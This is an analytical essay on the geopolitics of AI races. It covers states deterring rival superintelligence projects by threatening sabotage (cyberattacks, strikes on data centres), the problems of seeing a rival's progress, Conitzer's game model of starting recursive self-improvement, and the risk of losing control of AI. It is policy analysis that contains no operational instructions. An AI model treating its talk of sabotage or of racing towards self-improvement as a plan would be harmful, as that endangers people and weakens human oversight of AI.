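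Under this scheme, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack afterwards as in nuclear deterrence. Sabotage could begin with covert operations and escalate to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) lists what governments would need to do under the scheme: talk to each other, verify what they can, watch each other's projects, develop ways to sabotage them, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

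The threat of sabotage might be enough to slow AI development without an actual attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers mutual sabotage a possible default outcome, and notes that governments might restrain their own developers to avoid provoking an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race does.

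The value of sabotage depends on how long it works. In the earlier example, B keeps 0.50 a year if A's power stays level and 0.30 after the jump. In today's terms, preventing the jump forever is worth 1.8 years of the full benefits, and delaying it by one year is worth 0.18. Suppose a cyberattack has a 10 percent chance of starting a war in which B would lose ten years of benefits. The expected loss is one year of benefits, so the attack is worthwhile if it ends A's project but not if it delays the project by a year. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expresses doubt that sabotage could deny a rival progress at all, which would make the threat of sabotage hard to believe.

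#### Can rivals see progress?

AI Frontiers argues that governments would often misjudge each other. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and think it was about to pull ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a new model design that mattered more than chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers credited their success to better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite images.

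False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one large project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and agencies recognise 90 percent of the real bids but raise an alarm over 10 percent of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

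Collecting better evidence might take longer than the progress it was meant to detect. It would also require spies, who could steal the methods they found. A government that feared an attack would hide more, and each side might strike first because it expected the other to.

#### Where does the line lie?

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* identifies the proposal's main warning sign as fully autonomous AI research, not research in which AI assists people. The distinction is clear in principle, but developers are moving from one to the other gradually. If the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads rose from August's 26 percent to 40, then 60, then 80, no single increase would look worth risking a war.

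Experts with similar concerns also have trouble agreeing on where to draw the line. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer describes an October AI safety meeting where one group tried to list the conditions under which a developer could reasonably start recursive self-improvement. Their suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer systems to making sure AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. The group soon found it had to clarify what "recursive self-improvement" meant. Rival governments would also have to agree on a definition, and each would look for one that exempted its own projects.

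#### Can the two sides limit escalation?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Good security would undermine both abilities. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Developers have other reasons to improve security, such as preventing theft, so milder options like cyberattacks may be the first to disappear.

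Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney conclude in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that deterrence through mutual sabotage would fail. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* gives a reasonable answer to part of the criticism, saying that Russia, for instance, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. MIRI agrees that states won't remain passive. A government might therefore attempt sabotage even without the conditions for stable deterrence, so the criticisms are better evidence that sabotage would be dangerous than that nobody would try it.

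### Improvement spread over millions of systems

The debate about sabotage mostly concerns a single project racing towards superintelligence. When many deployed systems contribute to AI progress, a rival can usually see more of the improvement but stop less of it.

| Source of improvement | What a rival can see | What a rival would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Research inside a company | Little, because the best models and methods stay private | One company's staff and a few large data centres |
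| Learning from use | Each released version, which anyone with access can test | The data centres that serve customers and train on their sessions |
| Revenue | Much of it, from company accounts and filings | Customers and investors in many countries |
| Chips and factories | Buildings, power supplies and some trade | A few plants that are very hard to replace, which the attacker may also need |
| Published methods and open-weight models | Everything in them | Copies that are already on computers around the world |

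According to AI Frontiers, decentralised development is a problem for deterrence because intelligence agencies would have to watch many companies and sites at once. At least a dozen American laboratories were already developing leading models in 2025. Watching them all is harder than watching one project, even if each laboratory reveals more than that project would.

Spreading the work out also limits the damage from a single attack. If a country divided its AI compute equally among twenty sites and lost one, it would lose 5 percent. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, it would recover in about three weeks. If it lost a site holding half of its compute, recovery would take about nine months. An attacker who wanted to stop the country would have to hit many targets, which would look much more like a war than a strike on one site would.

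But a rival would also have less reason to attack. Open-weight models and published methods help both sides, so they may raise A's capability without greatly changing its chance of winning. The worst case for stability combines a widely used product with a private research loop. Rivals would see the released model and might think they were only three months behind, while the company used a far better one to build the next model.

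### Conitzer's game

Whether a state starts such a loop depends on what it expects others to do. Conitzer models this with two players, which could be companies or countries, that each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains 1, and each process started causes an expected loss of r to both players. If neither starts, both get 0.

At r = 0.75, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, so both start, even though both would be better off if neither did. A player that starts alone gets 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If both start, the risks add up and each gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is still better than the −0.75 a player gets by holding back while the other starts.

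The risks from two self-improvement processes may not add together. If self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, a second process adds no danger to the first. At r = 1.5, neither player would then want to start alone. But if one had already started, the other would gain the benefit by starting too, and would face the same danger either way. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, and it has two stable outcomes, one in which both players start and one in which neither does.

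Working through Conitzer's payoffs for other values of r gives the following results.

| Expected loss, r | If the risks add up | If a second process adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both start, and both lose | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

Conitzer compares the Stag Hunt to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Both might light candles out of habit, because their old ones were too small to start a fire. Conitzer suspects AI developers are in a similar position and thinks they should be able to agree to stop. He also thinks nobody understands the risks well enough to give r a value.

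In the version Conitzer analyses, one player's success harms the other only through the shared risk. Military power is different, because one state's gain can be another's loss. If each player loses 1 when the other starts, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for every r between 0 and 1, whether or not the risks add up. Rivalry can therefore push both states into a race that would have been good for both if they had cared only about their own benefits.

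The threat of sabotage could change the result. At r = 0.75, starting gives a player 0.25 more than holding back, whatever the other player does. A threat with an expected loss above 0.25 would make holding back the better choice, provided it applied only to a player that started. False alarms weaken deterrence because a state that expects an attack whether or not it holds back gains nothing by holding back.

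### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue in their October 2026 paper that by racing China to superintelligence, the United States would risk losing the race, starting a war, or losing control of the AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races. The third changes the case for racing because a country could win the race and still suffer the worst outcome.

A race could lead to war even if nobody planned one. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear state might automate its decision to launch. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system. AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so both sides might expect to win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers.

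A deliberate preventive war is less certain. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war over data centres that appear harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving extremely fast. Taiwan is an obvious place for a crisis to start because of its chip industry.

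The risk of losing control grows if developers save time by neglecting safety, and the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 41 percent.

Supporters of racing reply that a country with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down and work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. They say it also assumes the American government would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration intends to.

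They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. China doesn't publicly talk or act as though it is, and neither country's AI work is as secret as early nuclear weapons work was. The United States hasn't been consistent either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, but if China isn't racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

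### What governments did in 2026

The strongest government action came from the United States and affected an American company. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on July 1. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly did not require a licence. Lawfare's analysis calls the combination a licensing system in practice.

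The episode shows that wide use doesn't make a model hard for the developer's own government to stop. Customers around the world used Anthropic's models, but the company could withdraw them because they ran on servers it controlled. A foreign government couldn't have given the same order, and nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

A state that can halt its developers could, in principle, promise a rival that it would do so. Fearon's model lacks this kind of commitment. But the rival would need a way to check that the promise was being kept. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November the administration wouldn't explain the arrangement even to the American public, which suggests that such checks are a long way off.

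China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers some models, agents and computing clusters. It restricts running the listed models abroad, but not using them through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

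Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers did something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. China's draft controls and American limits on chip exports do the opposite by keeping sources of power at home. The Chinese draft's exemption for public technology limits its effect, since Chinese companies have already released many of their best models.

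Britain's proposal comes closest to addressing the causes of war in Fearon's theory. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Disclosure and checks could reduce secrecy between governments, but a statement of principles wouldn't stop a state from breaking its word after gaining a decisive advantage.

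None of these measures threatens a rival with sabotage or force. We would expect this if power were shifting too slowly to make an attack worthwhile, but equally if leaders didn't believe the forecasts or were deterred by nuclear weapons. Governments have also had little time to react, because most of the evidence that AI had sped up research at Anthropic became public only in the autumn. Their conduct in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what they would do during an intelligence explosion.

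### Reasons to expect stability

Interdependence makes war more expensive. A war over Taiwan could leave both the United States and China short of compute for years. In the example, though, B would accept the jump only if the yearly cost of war reached half of everything in dispute, and lost trade alone may not be that expensive. Germany and Britain went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. Export controls and domestic chip factories will also make the United States and China less dependent on each other over time.

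Gradual change is a stronger reason to expect peace. If developers in both countries keep learning from each other and organisations take years to adopt each new ability, A's chance of winning may rise by one or two percentage points a year, well below the limit in the example. This is the best argument for peace, but it is also an argument against the fast shift in power that the fourth step of the claim assumes. The argument fails if the shift comes from a single military breakthrough or from a model that one side has kept secret.

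Sharing can help keep shifts in power gradual. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's about states that bargain over sources of power, such as strategic territory. If each small transfer changes the chance of victory only slightly, the states never fight, because the rising state can always ask for a little less. Chips and access to models are easy to divide, so the leader in AI could give a nervous rival just enough to keep the peace. But the result doesn't cover power that keeps growing by itself.

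AI might eventually make promises easier to trust. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms-control agreements, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests reliable lie detection for leaders and AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. These tools would have to work, and rivals would have to believe that they worked, before the shift in power began.

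No government gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries would have the same reason to share solutions to AI safety problems, even if they could agree on nothing else. A country could share its solutions alone, without having to trust anyone.

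Fear of losing control can prevent a race only if both sides feel it. In Conitzer's game, a government that puts the expected loss at 1.5 won't start alone, but one that puts it at 0.25 will start whatever the other does. If a second process adds no risk, the cautious government then has a reason to follow, even though it still expects to be worse off than if neither had started.
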